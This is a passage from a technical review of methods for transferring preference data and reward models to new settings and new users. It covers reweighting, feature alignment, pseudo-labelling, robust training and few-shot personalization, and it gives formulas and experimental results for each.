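The value of the source follows from a nearest-neighbour argument. To predict an answer, average the answers to the k most similar comparisons, and let r be the distance to the furthest of them. The prediction has an error of about r^α because answer probabilities change with distance (α is their smoothness, with 1 meaning that they change at most in proportion) and a further error of about 1/√k from noise. The two are equal when k = r^(−2α). Of n_T target comparisons spread over d dimensions, about n_T r^d lie within distance r, but of n_S source comparisons only about n_S r^(d+γ) do. Both data sets therefore reach the same accuracy when

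n_T = n_S^[(2α + d) / (2α + d + γ)].

In the example, α = 1, d = 1 and γ = 1, so the exponent is 3/4. Up to constant factors, 10,000 coding comparisons are equivalent to 1,000 letter comparisons. Another 100 letter comparisons would lower the excess error by only 3–6%, depending on how often options nearly tie. If γ were infinite, the 10,000 coding comparisons would be equivalent to about one letter comparison, and another 100 letter comparisons would lower the excess error substantially.

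Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can improve on these rates, even with unlimited unlabelled data from both settings. They also give a procedure that does not need γ as an input. It requests an answer to a target comparison only if too few of the nearest comparisons already have answers. In the example, the procedure is unlikely to request any answers if the target set is smaller than about 100 comparisons, again apart from a constant.

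Much of this pessimism comes from assuming nothing about preferences except smoothness. In Ge and colleagues' example of two spheres that barely meet, the transfer exponent γ is infinite, yet a correct linear model transfers well because it extrapolates. The exponent is the better guide when developers have no reason to trust the form of their reward model.

Cai, Cai and Li (2022), in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, find the same exponent for systems that learn one option's reward at a time, such as recommender systems. They replace n_S with κn_S, where κ measures how evenly the old system tried its options: it must have chosen each of its K options with probability at least κ/K in every situation. If a shop with two options showed one of them 95% of the time, κ is 0.1, and 10,000 records count as 1,000 before the exponent applies. With an exponent of 3/4, they are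 equivalent to about 178 new records. Records of direct comparisons avoid this loss because every answer concerns both options.

The best algorithm in Cai and colleagues' analysis requires the smoothness of the reward functions as an input. In general, no method can learn this smoothness from the data and still achieve the best regret for every degree of it. Cai and colleagues get within a logarithmic factor of the best regret by assuming self-similarity, which roughly rules out functions that look smoother at coarse scales than they are at fine ones.

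### A short vector for each new user

Source data from many people can also reduce the number of things a system has to learn about the next person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give user h the score

r_h(s, a) = w_h · φ(s, a).

Here φ is a list of d reward features shared by all users, and w_h is the user vector, which represents how much this person likes or dislikes each feature. Training on many raters fits the features and the raters' vectors together, so nobody has to name the features in advance. For a new user, the system freezes φ and fits only w_h. The probability of preferring a to b is σ(w_h · [φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)]), so fitting w_h is ordinary logistic regression with d unknowns, and every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum.

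Several dozen weights are still a lot to estimate from a short questionnaire. In simulations, Barreto and colleagues used 30 comparisons to fit a user's weights on 32 learned features. In general, some set of 32 weights fits any 30 answers perfectly, so the fitting has to penalize large weights or stop early. Either method again assumes something about where the weights probably lie.

The break-even calculation extends to user vectors. If the d features vary independently by one unit and the user is nearly indifferent, target data alone match an exact source vector at

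n = 4d / ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared shifts. If one of 32 weights shifts by 0.5, this is 512 comparisons instead of 16, because the target data have to re-estimate 31 weights that were already right. With three or more weights, developers can also gain something without knowing the shift. The James–Stein estimator, a classical result in statistics, pulls the target estimates towards the source values by an amount that depends on the distance between them. For normal errors of equal variance, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the target data alone for any true shift. The gain is small if the shift is large, and single weights can become less accurate.

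Barreto and colleagues also ask how many raters the training data should include. For a fixed model, m raters and n comparisons from each, with probability at least 1 − ε,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/ε).

The losses run from 0 to 1, A is their average variance within a user, and B is the variance of the average loss between users. More comparisons per rater shrink A/n but not B, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never falls to zero. With A = 0.05, B = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bound is:

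| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater. But the bound only describes how accurately the data measure an existing model's loss. Training reward features requires more comparisons per rater, because one answer is too little to learn a person's vector or to distinguish different tastes from noise.

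A further bound, for the model that training selects, replaces g with ln(2N/ε), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class. Without further assumptions, Barreto and colleagues' upper limit on ln N grows with the number of users, times the number of possible requests, times the square of the number of possible replies. With 1,000 users, 1,000 requests and 10 replies, the bound would be uninformative until the developers had more than 100 million raters. The paper mentions tighter bounds for logistic regression. The practical lesson of the result is that varied raters are important.

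### Users whose preferences the features cannot express

The method can exactly represent a new user who combines the features in a way that no rater did, but not a preference that depends on something missing from the features. If two replies have the same features, the model gives each a 0.50 probability of being preferred, however many comparisons the user answers.

If the missing property tends to accompany a recorded one, the fit can look successful at first. Suppose a user gives source citations a weight of +2 and does not care about length, but length is the only shared feature. In 80% of this user's coding comparisons the longer reply is the one with citations, and in the rest it is the shorter one. The user then picks the longer reply

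0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73%

of the time, and the model learns a length weight of about +1. If the proportions are reversed for letters, the user picks the longer letter 27% of the time while the model still predicts 73%. A few letter comparisons would change the weight to about −1, but the log loss could not fall below 0.58. A model with a feature for citations could reach 0.37.

The simulated users of Barreto and colleagues do not test this case, because all 8,192 possible users combine the same 13 properties. A loss that stays high as the user gives more answers is a warning sign, although inconsistent answers produce the same pattern. Developers could then add a handcrafted feature, which the linear form makes easy, or retrain the features on data from more varied raters.

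### Choosing questions for the target setting

Developers can also get more from a small budget by choosing which comparisons to ask about. Suppose they can put 100 coding comparisons to the user of the running example, and 90% of the eventual letter pairs differ in formality. With b questions about brevity and f about formality, the excess log loss on letters is about

½ × (0.1/b + 0.9/f).

Questions in the usual coding proportions (90 and 10) give 0.046. An even split, which measures both weights equally well, gives 0.010. The best split for the letters, 25 and 75, gives 0.008. Most of the gain comes from moving away from the source proportions, and knowing the exact target proportions adds little. Knowing them would add more if the target did not depend on some of the weights.

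The usual rule for choosing questions maximizes mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about all the weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) replace it with a rule that can concentrate on target predictions. For each possible question Q, their method computes

Σ_y E[P(y | Q, w) × P(y | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(y | Q, w)].

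The sum is over the possible answers y, and w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn independently from those still plausible. The function f measures how closely the two vectors agree, for example about a set of unlabelled target comparisons. A question therefore scores well if the vectors that remain plausible after either answer would make similar predictions in the target. Differences between vectors do not affect the score if they do not change these predictions.

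In the main simulation, options had 15 features. All of them followed a standard normal distribution in the source, but ten clustered tightly around −1 and +1 in the target. Across 50 randomly chosen users, both versions of the new rule beat mutual information on both measures of agreement with the true reward. The reason is not entirely clear, because the ten features kept a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, so the shift gave no weight an obviously larger role in the target. Each version did best on the measure it optimized, so part of the advantage may come from using the same measure for optimization and evaluation.

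Ellis and colleagues also found an advantage when they moved a reward from one simulated robot arm to another, and from Reddit comments on veterinary questions to comments on philosophy. In every experiment, a program answered the questions using a reward that was the same in both settings. The results therefore support the method only under covariate shift. If δ is not zero, some of the questions have to come from the target setting.

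Developers of assistants that act may be able to choose the situations in which they observe the user. When 10% of its changes went wrong, the earlier coding assistant could not separate the value of a success from the value of a failure. Observations from a setting with an 11% failure rate would barely help, because an error of 0.01 in the expected reward estimated there would change the estimated value of a failure by 0.9. With a 30% failure rate, the same error would change it by only 0.045.

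Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure for learning a reward from demonstrations. The method first observes an expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it has measured least well. If the initial phase is long enough, the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n over the next n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. A new environment adds a further error if behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments cannot remove this error.

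With 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. Some of the mazes it chose most often had no reachable goal. These were useful because the expert's aimless movement showed that the ordinary squares were all equally good. Choosing brought no advantage in tests where every environment revealed the same information. Villin and colleagues simulated an expert who followed the assumed model exactly, in worlds small enough to solve without approximation. An assistant's developers could vary a simulated task in this way, but they have much less control over the situations in which real users show what they want.

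## Experiments with no labels from the new setting

Without preference judgments from the target setting, developers can reweight the source comparisons, align the features of the two settings, have another model supply the missing judgments, or limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. Researchers have tried all four methods on language models, mostly ones with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

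The results are either accuracies or win rates. Accuracy is the share of target comparisons in which a reward model scores the preferred option higher, and guessing gives 0.50. A win rate is the share of requests on which a judge, usually another model, prefers a trained assistant's reply to a fixed reference reply. Win rates also depend on the reference replies, so a drop from 60% in one setting to 40% in another may only mean that the second setting's references are better.

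### Reweighting after the assistant has changed

Ackermann and colleagues keep the users and requests the same and change only the assistant, which learns through reinforcement learning to write replies that a reward model scores higher. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour. Their method splits this training into stages of 100,000 practice replies. After each stage, it retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, with importance weights for the current assistant. The next stage penalises departures from that version of the assistant instead of the original, because the retrained reward model should be more accurate near it.

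An existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than people, picked the better reply in each of 278,496 pairs and later judged the finished assistants. It always chose the reply with the higher score, so its choices had none of the inconsistency of human ones. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and answering short chatbot requests (a shortened version of AlpacaFarm).

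The table shows win rates after three stages. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Task and assistant | DPO | PPO | Staged reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
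| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO, a variant of PPO) | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over multiple training runs (three). The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably partly due to a poor PPO run, since PPO did much worse there than DPO.

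It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. In a single-run breakdown for Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the reference point of the penalty produced about two thirds of that gain, reaching 67.5%. The full method with two stages, which uses one reweighted reward model, reached 68.6%, only 1.1 points more. The breakdown doesn't include a version that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same, which would isolate the effect of the weights.

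The weights may have had little effect, because they were nearly equal. The exponent of 0.001 kept every weight below about 1.002. Ackermann and colleagues also tried exponents up to 0.03, which would turn the earlier example weight of 600 million into 1.8. Win rates showed no steady trend as the exponent rose. They were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The researchers used unmodified weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units. There the method came close to the best possible behaviour in three stages, while PPO stopped improving early.

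The gains don't depend on one judge. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, both labelled the pairs and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Staged training took 19% longer than PPO. Regardless of why it works, staged training looks worth trying for developers who keep retraining an assistant for the same users. It hasn't been tried on new users or new kinds of request.

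### Aligning the features of two settings

DIAL, the method of Wu and Choudhury, adds two small output networks, or heads, to a language model (Gemma 2B in their tests). The reward head turns the model's internal features of a reply into a score. The critic head measures how far apart the source and target features are. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of source comparisons with answers and target replies without answers.
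2. Hold the language model fixed and train the critic to give source replies higher values than target replies. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, so that the gap between the two averages approximates the Wasserstein distance.
3. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the language model to make this gap smaller.
4. Use the source answers to train the reward head and the language model on the usual log loss.

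The critic and the language model are therefore trained against each other, while training on the source answers keeps the features useful for telling good replies from bad ones. Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with reward models trained only on source comparisons, and with two variants also trained to predict either the preferred source replies or unlabelled target text.

| Test | Source only | Better of the text-prediction variants | DIAL | Trained on target answers |
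|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai or Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to ordinary English (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Essay fragments to full essays (Pearson) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Essay fragments to full essays (Spearman) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The language test uses answers to questions from three Reddit forums on legal advice, science and simple explanations. A translation program produced the Korean, Thai and Chinese versions, and the recorded preferences stayed the same. This is covariate shift by construction, apart from whatever the translation changed. DIAL matched a reward model trained on target answers and beat source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. It fell slightly behind in the ninth, where source-only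 training was as good as training on target answers.

The second test used posts from the same forums as the target. For the source, another language model rewrote those posts in formal English. The preferences again came from the same people. DIAL closed a little over half of the gap between training only on the source and training on target answers.

The safety test has no domain shift. Wu and Choudhury drew both the ten labelled examples and the 130,000 unlabelled "target" examples from the same safety data set. Average accuracy rose from 0.845 to 0.920 with DIAL, which shows that unlabelled data can make up for a shortage of labels, but that is a different problem from moving preferences to a new setting. The result also depended on which ten examples were drawn. In one of the three draws, accuracy was 0.82 without DIAL and 0.85 with it, with a standard error of 0.04 on the DIAL figure.

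Essay scoring is the hardest of the four transfers. The source data are pieces of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of roughly 10 to 100 words, and the target data are whole essays of about 200 to 600 words. The reward model's scores should correlate with human grades. DIAL reached a Pearson correlation of 0.577, while a model trained on target grades reached 0.857, so DIAL closed only 18% of the gap left by source-only training. The headline result is a rise in Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, from 0.508 to 0.556. Both text-prediction variants did slightly better on that measure, at 0.562 and 0.558. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so DIAL showed no advantage over adding a text-prediction task.

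The grading criteria may have changed here along with the length. For example, graders can judge the organization of a whole essay but can hardly judge that of a single rebuttal. If the criteria did change, part of the missing correlation is due to conditional shift, which alignment cannot correct. The four tests fit the theory, since DIAL did best where the wording changed but the judgments stayed the same.

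Wu and Choudhury also studied shortcuts with the odd-one-out task described earlier, using lists of five foods. Across 20 pairs of food categories, source-only models chose correctly in 32% of target lists and models trained with DIAL in 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. Some source-only models did worse than guessing. One trained on lists of fruit picked the right item in only 9% of snack lists, and DIAL raised this to 46%. Unlabelled target data therefore removed much of the shortcut's effect, but far from all of it.

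In a further experiment on Korean legal advice, Wu and Choudhury fixed the total number of examples and varied the mix of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Accuracy peaked at about 60% source and 40% target. Developers who can collect only a limited amount of data should therefore include some unlabelled target examples, not just more labelled source examples.

### Letting a larger model supply the answers

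Pseudo-labelling replaces missing human answers with answers from a model. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write replies to requests from the new setting. They recorded each reply as preferred to the existing human-written one, then trained two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on these comparisons.

Karouzos and colleagues tested five training objectives: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation of preferred replies with a term that compares them with rejected ones. They also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates example replies.

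The largest shift was from summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,000 human comparisons, to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-5 nano judged the results against human-written summaries. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitation of source summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
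| The same, then DPO on source comparisons | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then PPO with a source reward model | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| The same, then GRPO with a source reward model | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Imitation of the larger model's source summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Imitation and DPO on source pseudo-labels | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Imitation of the larger model's target summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Imitation and DPO on target pseudo-labels | 95.8% | 78.5% |

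Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by the gap between the source and target win rates. The gap is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO with source data, and they conclude that DPO specializes too much in the source. But the gaps differ because DPO is far ahead on Reddit posts, the source. On news, the target, DPO, PPO and GRPO all win 58–60% of the time, so a developer who only needs news summaries would have little reason to prefer one over the others.

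The model without any preference training also has a gap, of 29 points, so most of DPO's 32-point gap cannot be a failure to transfer preferences. A better measure of transfer is how much training on the source comparisons improves on imitation alone. DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit posts and by 22 on news, so roughly three quarters of the benefit carried over.

Target pseudo-labels gave much higher win rates than source data. To find out why, Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model write summaries of Reddit posts. Training on these raised the news win rate by 5 to 8 points over human source data, while training on the larger model's news summaries added a further 16 points for DPO and 39 for imitation. Most of the gain therefore came from training on news text. With only a tenth of the pseudo-labels, the news win rate was still high, at 83.7% for imitation and 77.1%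 for DPO.

The pseudo-labels don't use the source comparisons, so these gains are not evidence that old preferences transferred. The smaller model learns to write like the larger one, and on news, imitation alone did better than imitation followed by DPO. The test is also nearly circular. In a check of 200 target pairs, the judge, GPT-5 nano, preferred the larger model's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time, so a smaller model that copies those summaries well is almost certain to get a high win rate. Karouzos and colleagues compared this judge with human annotators for question answering, but not for news summaries.

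Developers who have no larger model can also train on unlabelled text from the new setting, in this case human-written news summaries without any comparisons between them. A model that learned to imitate news summaries, then Reddit summaries, and was then trained with DPO on the Reddit comparisons won 65.6% of the time on news. Leaving out the Reddit imitation step reduced this to 56.8%. The order also mattered when the model was trained by imitation alone, with a win rate of 56.4% for news first and 35.2% for Reddit first.

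#### The cost in diversity

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and measured their diversity in meaning as 1 minus the average similarity of their embeddings. Diversity was 0.46 after training to imitate source summaries and 0.24 after DPO on source comparisons. With target pseudo-labels, it was 0.07 or 0.08 after imitation, DPO, KTO or ORPO, but 0.22 after PPO and 0.25 after GRPO.

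Summaries of different articles also became more alike. After DPO on pseudo-labels, the model summarized pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with the same formula: what "the article discusses", then what "the author" does. About 10% of its summaries and of the larger model's followed this formula, compared with only about 0.2% of the human ones. The judge evaluates one summary at a time, so it cannot detect the repetition.

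This loss matters for personal preferences because, if nearly all the candidate replies say the same thing in the same way, a user who wants a different style has nothing better to choose, and comparisons between them reveal little about the user's taste. Pseudo-labels also apply the larger model's preferences to every user in the target setting.

#### Cooking questions and harmful requests

A second test moved from Reddit questions for engineers to questions about cooking. The gaps were small, and Karouzos and colleagues say the shift left helpfulness largely unaffected. However, Llama's win rate on cooking questions was 61.4% before any training and 61.5% after imitation and DPO on the engineers' data. The training had no measurable effect on the cooking questions, so the small gap doesn't show that the preferences transferred.

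The judge's instructions also affected the result. The engineer-trained model answered a question about the vegetables under a roasting turkey by explaining how they keep fat from smoking or starting an oven fire. The standard judge tended to accept such answers. When the judge was instructed to penalize answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the engineer-trained model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the model trained with DPO on cooking pseudo-labels rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Evaluations that use a general idea of helpfulness can therefore miss the preferences that differ between settings.

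The last test moved from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm. An automatic moderation tool measured the share of safe replies. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons gave Llama 43.9% safe replies on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, so it had learned little to transfer. With target pseudo-labels, the share for violence rose to 95.6%. But the developers had written the target preference into the larger model's instructions by telling it to decline dangerous requests and suggest safe alternatives. This is sensible when developers know what they want, but it doesn't help them find out what a user wants.

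### Limiting how far the features move

Training on source comparisons may harm transfer by replacing general features from pretraining with features that suit only the source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests a remedy for reward models in zero-shot transfer, using a weak-to-strong learning setup. A small teacher model learns from half of a data set's labelled comparisons and then labels the other half. A larger student model learns only from the teacher's labels.

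The experiments cover three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Within each group, every data set serves as the source in turn and the other two as targets. The teachers have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. Three metrics compare their accuracies:

Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain = student on source − teacher on source

Absolute OOD Gain = student on target − teacher on target

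Net Transfer Score = Absolute OOD Gain − any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the source

Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time on the source and 60% on the target, and its student 68% and 66%. The raw gain, measured on the source, is −2 points. The out-of-distribution (OOD) gain, measured on the target, is +6, and the net score is their sum, +4. The net score therefore counts any loss on the source against a method's gain on the target. In one case, a method called SEAM gained 9.95 points on a target but lost 15.67 on the source, for a net score of −5.72. All three metrics are relative to the teacher, so a student that improves on its teacher from 51% to 55% gets the same score as one that improves from 80% to 84%.

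The proposed remedy, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared difference between the two models' features

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the joint error in the earlier bounds. The features are the model's last-layer activations for each token of the two replies. Training takes about 14% longer, but the finished reward model runs at its usual speed because the frozen copy is discarded after training.

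The next table shows the gains over the teacher, in percentage points, for a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. L2-SP is an older method that penalizes changes to the model's parameters instead of its features.

| Training | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) | UltraFeedback (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
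| Anchor | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Even early stopping beats ordinary training on both targets, so developers can get part of the benefit without extra training. Anchor did best with the weakest of the three penalties tested, and an even weaker one might do better. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons across the three metrics, both model families, and all sources and targets. But it did not always help. On Anthropic Helpful, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.61 points worse than its teacher with Anchor and 0.04 points worse without it.

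Anchor's average improvement is modest. On the targets, ordinary students were 6.37 points below the ceiling set by strong models trained on correct labels, and Anchor students were 5.45 points below it. Only 0.23 points of the Anchor students' gap came from the teacher's mistakes. The other 5.2 would remain even if every source label were correct, so the shift between data sets accounts for nearly all of the gap.

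The paper warns that its data sets differ in their requests, the style and origin of their replies, the labelling procedure, and what the labellers were supposed to prefer. It does not separate these causes or claim that drifting features are the only source of the failures. The warning also applies to the 5.2 points. Some may reflect unfamiliar text, which better features could handle, and some may reflect conditional shift.

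### Training for the worst case

Developers who don't know what the target will look like can train for a set of possible targets. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the model's highest average loss across all distributions within some distance of the source. How developers measure that distance determines what the method protects against. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 version for DPO by Xu and colleagues.

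One choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q/P) under the new distribution Q, where P is the source. The highest average loss within a distance ρ of the source is

min over τ > 0 of { τ log E_S[exp(loss/τ)] + τρ }.

The worst distribution weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so comparisons that the model predicts badly count more in training. Unlike importance weights, these weights require no target data. A small τ corresponds to a large distance and a more cautious model.

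In the running example, take τ = 1 and a model with separate weights for brevity and formality. The exponential of the log loss is 1 divided by the probability of the observed answer, so for pairs that differ in brevity, training minimizes

0.73/p + 0.27/(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the briefer reply. The minimum is at p = 0.62 instead of the true 0.73, which corresponds to a brevity weight of +0.5. The formality weight likewise becomes −0.5. The model still ranks every pair correctly but is less confident than it should be.

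In the misspecified model with one shared weight, the fitted weight moves from +0.78 to +0.39. This reduces the loss on letters from 0.91 to 0.78 and slightly raises the loss on code, from 0.62 to 0.64. But the model still predicts that the user prefers formal letters, and its loss on letters is still higher than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 0.50.

More caution can make the model useless. The distribution of letters lies at a KL distance of

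0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) = 1.76

from the distribution of coding answers. A guarantee that covers the letters therefore needs ρ to be at least 1.76. But that set also contains a distribution in which every pair differs in brevity and the user always picks the longer reply. Such comparisons make up 0.9 × 0.27 = 24% of the source, so their distance is only log(1/0.24) = 1.42. To be safe against this case too, the model has to set both weights to zero and predict 0.50 for every pair. Yet the ordinary unweighted fit would have found the true weights and worked perfectly well on the letters.

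The problem is that the set lets the answers change as freely as the options do. If developers allow only the shares of the different pairs to change, the true weights have the lowest possible loss on every kind of pair, so protection doesn't raise the loss when the model class is right. With one shared weight, the safest choice is then 0, which raises the loss on code from 0.62 to 0.69 and lowers the loss on letters from 0.91 to 0.69. Developers could be cautious only where they expect a change by setting separate limits for changes in the mix of users, the requests and the answers, but they would have to choose each limit without target answers.

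The Wasserstein distance instead allows the features of each comparison to move by a limited average amount. For a linear reward model whose features can take any value, and with the answers held fixed, the highest average loss is

average source loss + ρ × length of the weight vector.

This is the standard penalty on large weights. With ρ = 0.05, it shrinks the brevity weight in the running example from +1 to +0.75 and the formality weight from −1 to −0.26. The formality weight shrinks more because fewer coding pairs provide evidence about it, although formality matters more for the letters.

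### Which methods have been compared directly

Ackermann and colleagues compared reweighting with a form of pseudo-labelling in which the assistant writes ten replies to a request, a program groups them by meaning, and a reply from the largest group counts as preferred. On summaries with Pythia 1B, pseudo-labelling reached a win rate of 57.1%, below both PPO and reweighting. On chatbot requests with the same model, it reached 23.6%, close to the 24.5% for reweighting. They wrote their own version of the pseudo-labelling method because they found no public code. The labels came from the assistant itself, so the result does not apply to pseudo-labels from a larger model.

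In Wu and Choudhury's experiments, alignment works better than text prediction when the language or formality changes, but its advantage is unclear when the text changes from fragments to essays. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares Anchor with other ways of limiting change, but not with methods that use unlabelled target data.

Reweighting, which Ackermann and colleagues tested, and alignment both address the shift that occurs while an assistant trains, but no experiment compares them. Wu and Choudhury tested an alignment method, DIAL, on this shift with 227 requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful, and updated the reward model after every pass through them. The assistant learned faster and did better on held-out requests than with a fixed reward model.

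Alignment and pseudo-labels from a larger model have not been compared directly either. Both have been tested on Reddit questions and answers, but on different forums, and one was measured by accuracy and the other by win rate. None of the four studies tested worst-case training. All four used the pooled judgments of many people or the judgments of a model, so none tested how well a single user's preferences transfer to a new setting.

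## Experiments with a few comparisons from each new user

Few-shot personalization, or personalization from a handful of a user's own answers, can mean either adapting to a new user in a familiar setting or applying what a system has learned about a user to a new setting. Most experiments test only the first. The model trains on many users' comparisons, receives a new user's answers to a few questions, and is then tested on more questions of the same kind.

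The methods differ in how they use the new user's answers. Some fit a user vector to them. Some train briefly on them, from a starting point chosen to make brief training effective. Others put them in a language model's input without retraining it.

### Fitting a user vector

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form as the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues. Its method, PReF, adds a way to choose which questions to ask each new user.

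PReF learns its features from a table with one row for each user and one column for each pair of replies. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few patterns, gives starting values for the features and the user vectors. Training on the log loss then refines both, with a penalty on large user vectors. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more between training runs.

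For a new user, the features stay fixed and the method works as follows:

1. Ask about a random request and a random pair of replies.
2. Fit the user vector to all the answers so far by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Compute the matrix H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI, which is the Fisher information from the pairs already asked about plus a term for the penalty, whose strength is β. H is small in directions about which the answers say little.
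4. Find the direction in which H is smallest, and have a language model write two replies that differ in that direction.
5. Ask the user to choose between them, and return to step 2.

Suppose the user in the running example has answered 13 questions about brevity and two about formality. If p(1 − p) = 0.20 and we ignore the penalty, H is 2.6 for brevity and 0.4 for formality, so the next pair will differ in formality. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

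Most of the tests used simulated users. Each of the 84 users in the Attributes data set has two traits, such as preferring verbose replies and preferring formal ones, and GPT-4o plays the user from a prompt that names both traits. The researchers held out a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs. They compared PReF with two earlier methods, VPL and PAL. VPL uses a trained network to turn a user's comparisons into a vector. PAL represents each user by an ideal point and scores replies by their distance from it.

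| Comparisons from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as AUC, which measures how well the scores predict the user's choices (guessing gives 50%), but the table's caption calls them win rates. Either way, PReF gained most of its advantage within ten answers. A separate reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

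PReF needs several users to judge the same pairs. PRISM, a data set of conversations between about 1,500 people and various language models, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants based on their survey answers. In this version, a judge preferred PReF's replies to unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Replies that followed the instructions each participant had written for an assistant won 61.9% of the time. The comparison would be more persuasive if the participants had judged the replies themselves.

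*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) also fits a user vector, but requires its weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. A user's reward function is then a weighted average of the shared base functions. This prevents extreme fits, but the model can't represent a user whose taste is stronger than that of every base function. The model also needs at least one base function that rewards formality and one that penalizes it to serve both users who like formality and users who dislike it.

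With nine comparisons from each of 1,000 new users, LoRe predicted 93.3–96.1% of their choices on PersonalLLM, a data set with simulated users. A single model trained for everyone predicted 86.4–93.1%. The simulation suits LoRe, though, because each user's score for a reply is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. Each comparison also sets the user's favourite of eight replies against their least favourite, so close choices are rare.

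### PReF with real volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 requests, each with two replies. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to fit the volunteer's vector over features it had learned from simulated users in the Attributes data. The other 15 requests were random and served as the test. The volunteers did not know when the test began.

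In the test, each volunteer compared GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a revision of it. To produce the revision, the researchers generated many versions of the answer, each written to suit a random pair of traits, and selected the one that scored highest under the volunteer's vector. Volunteers with no preference could say so, which counted as a tie.

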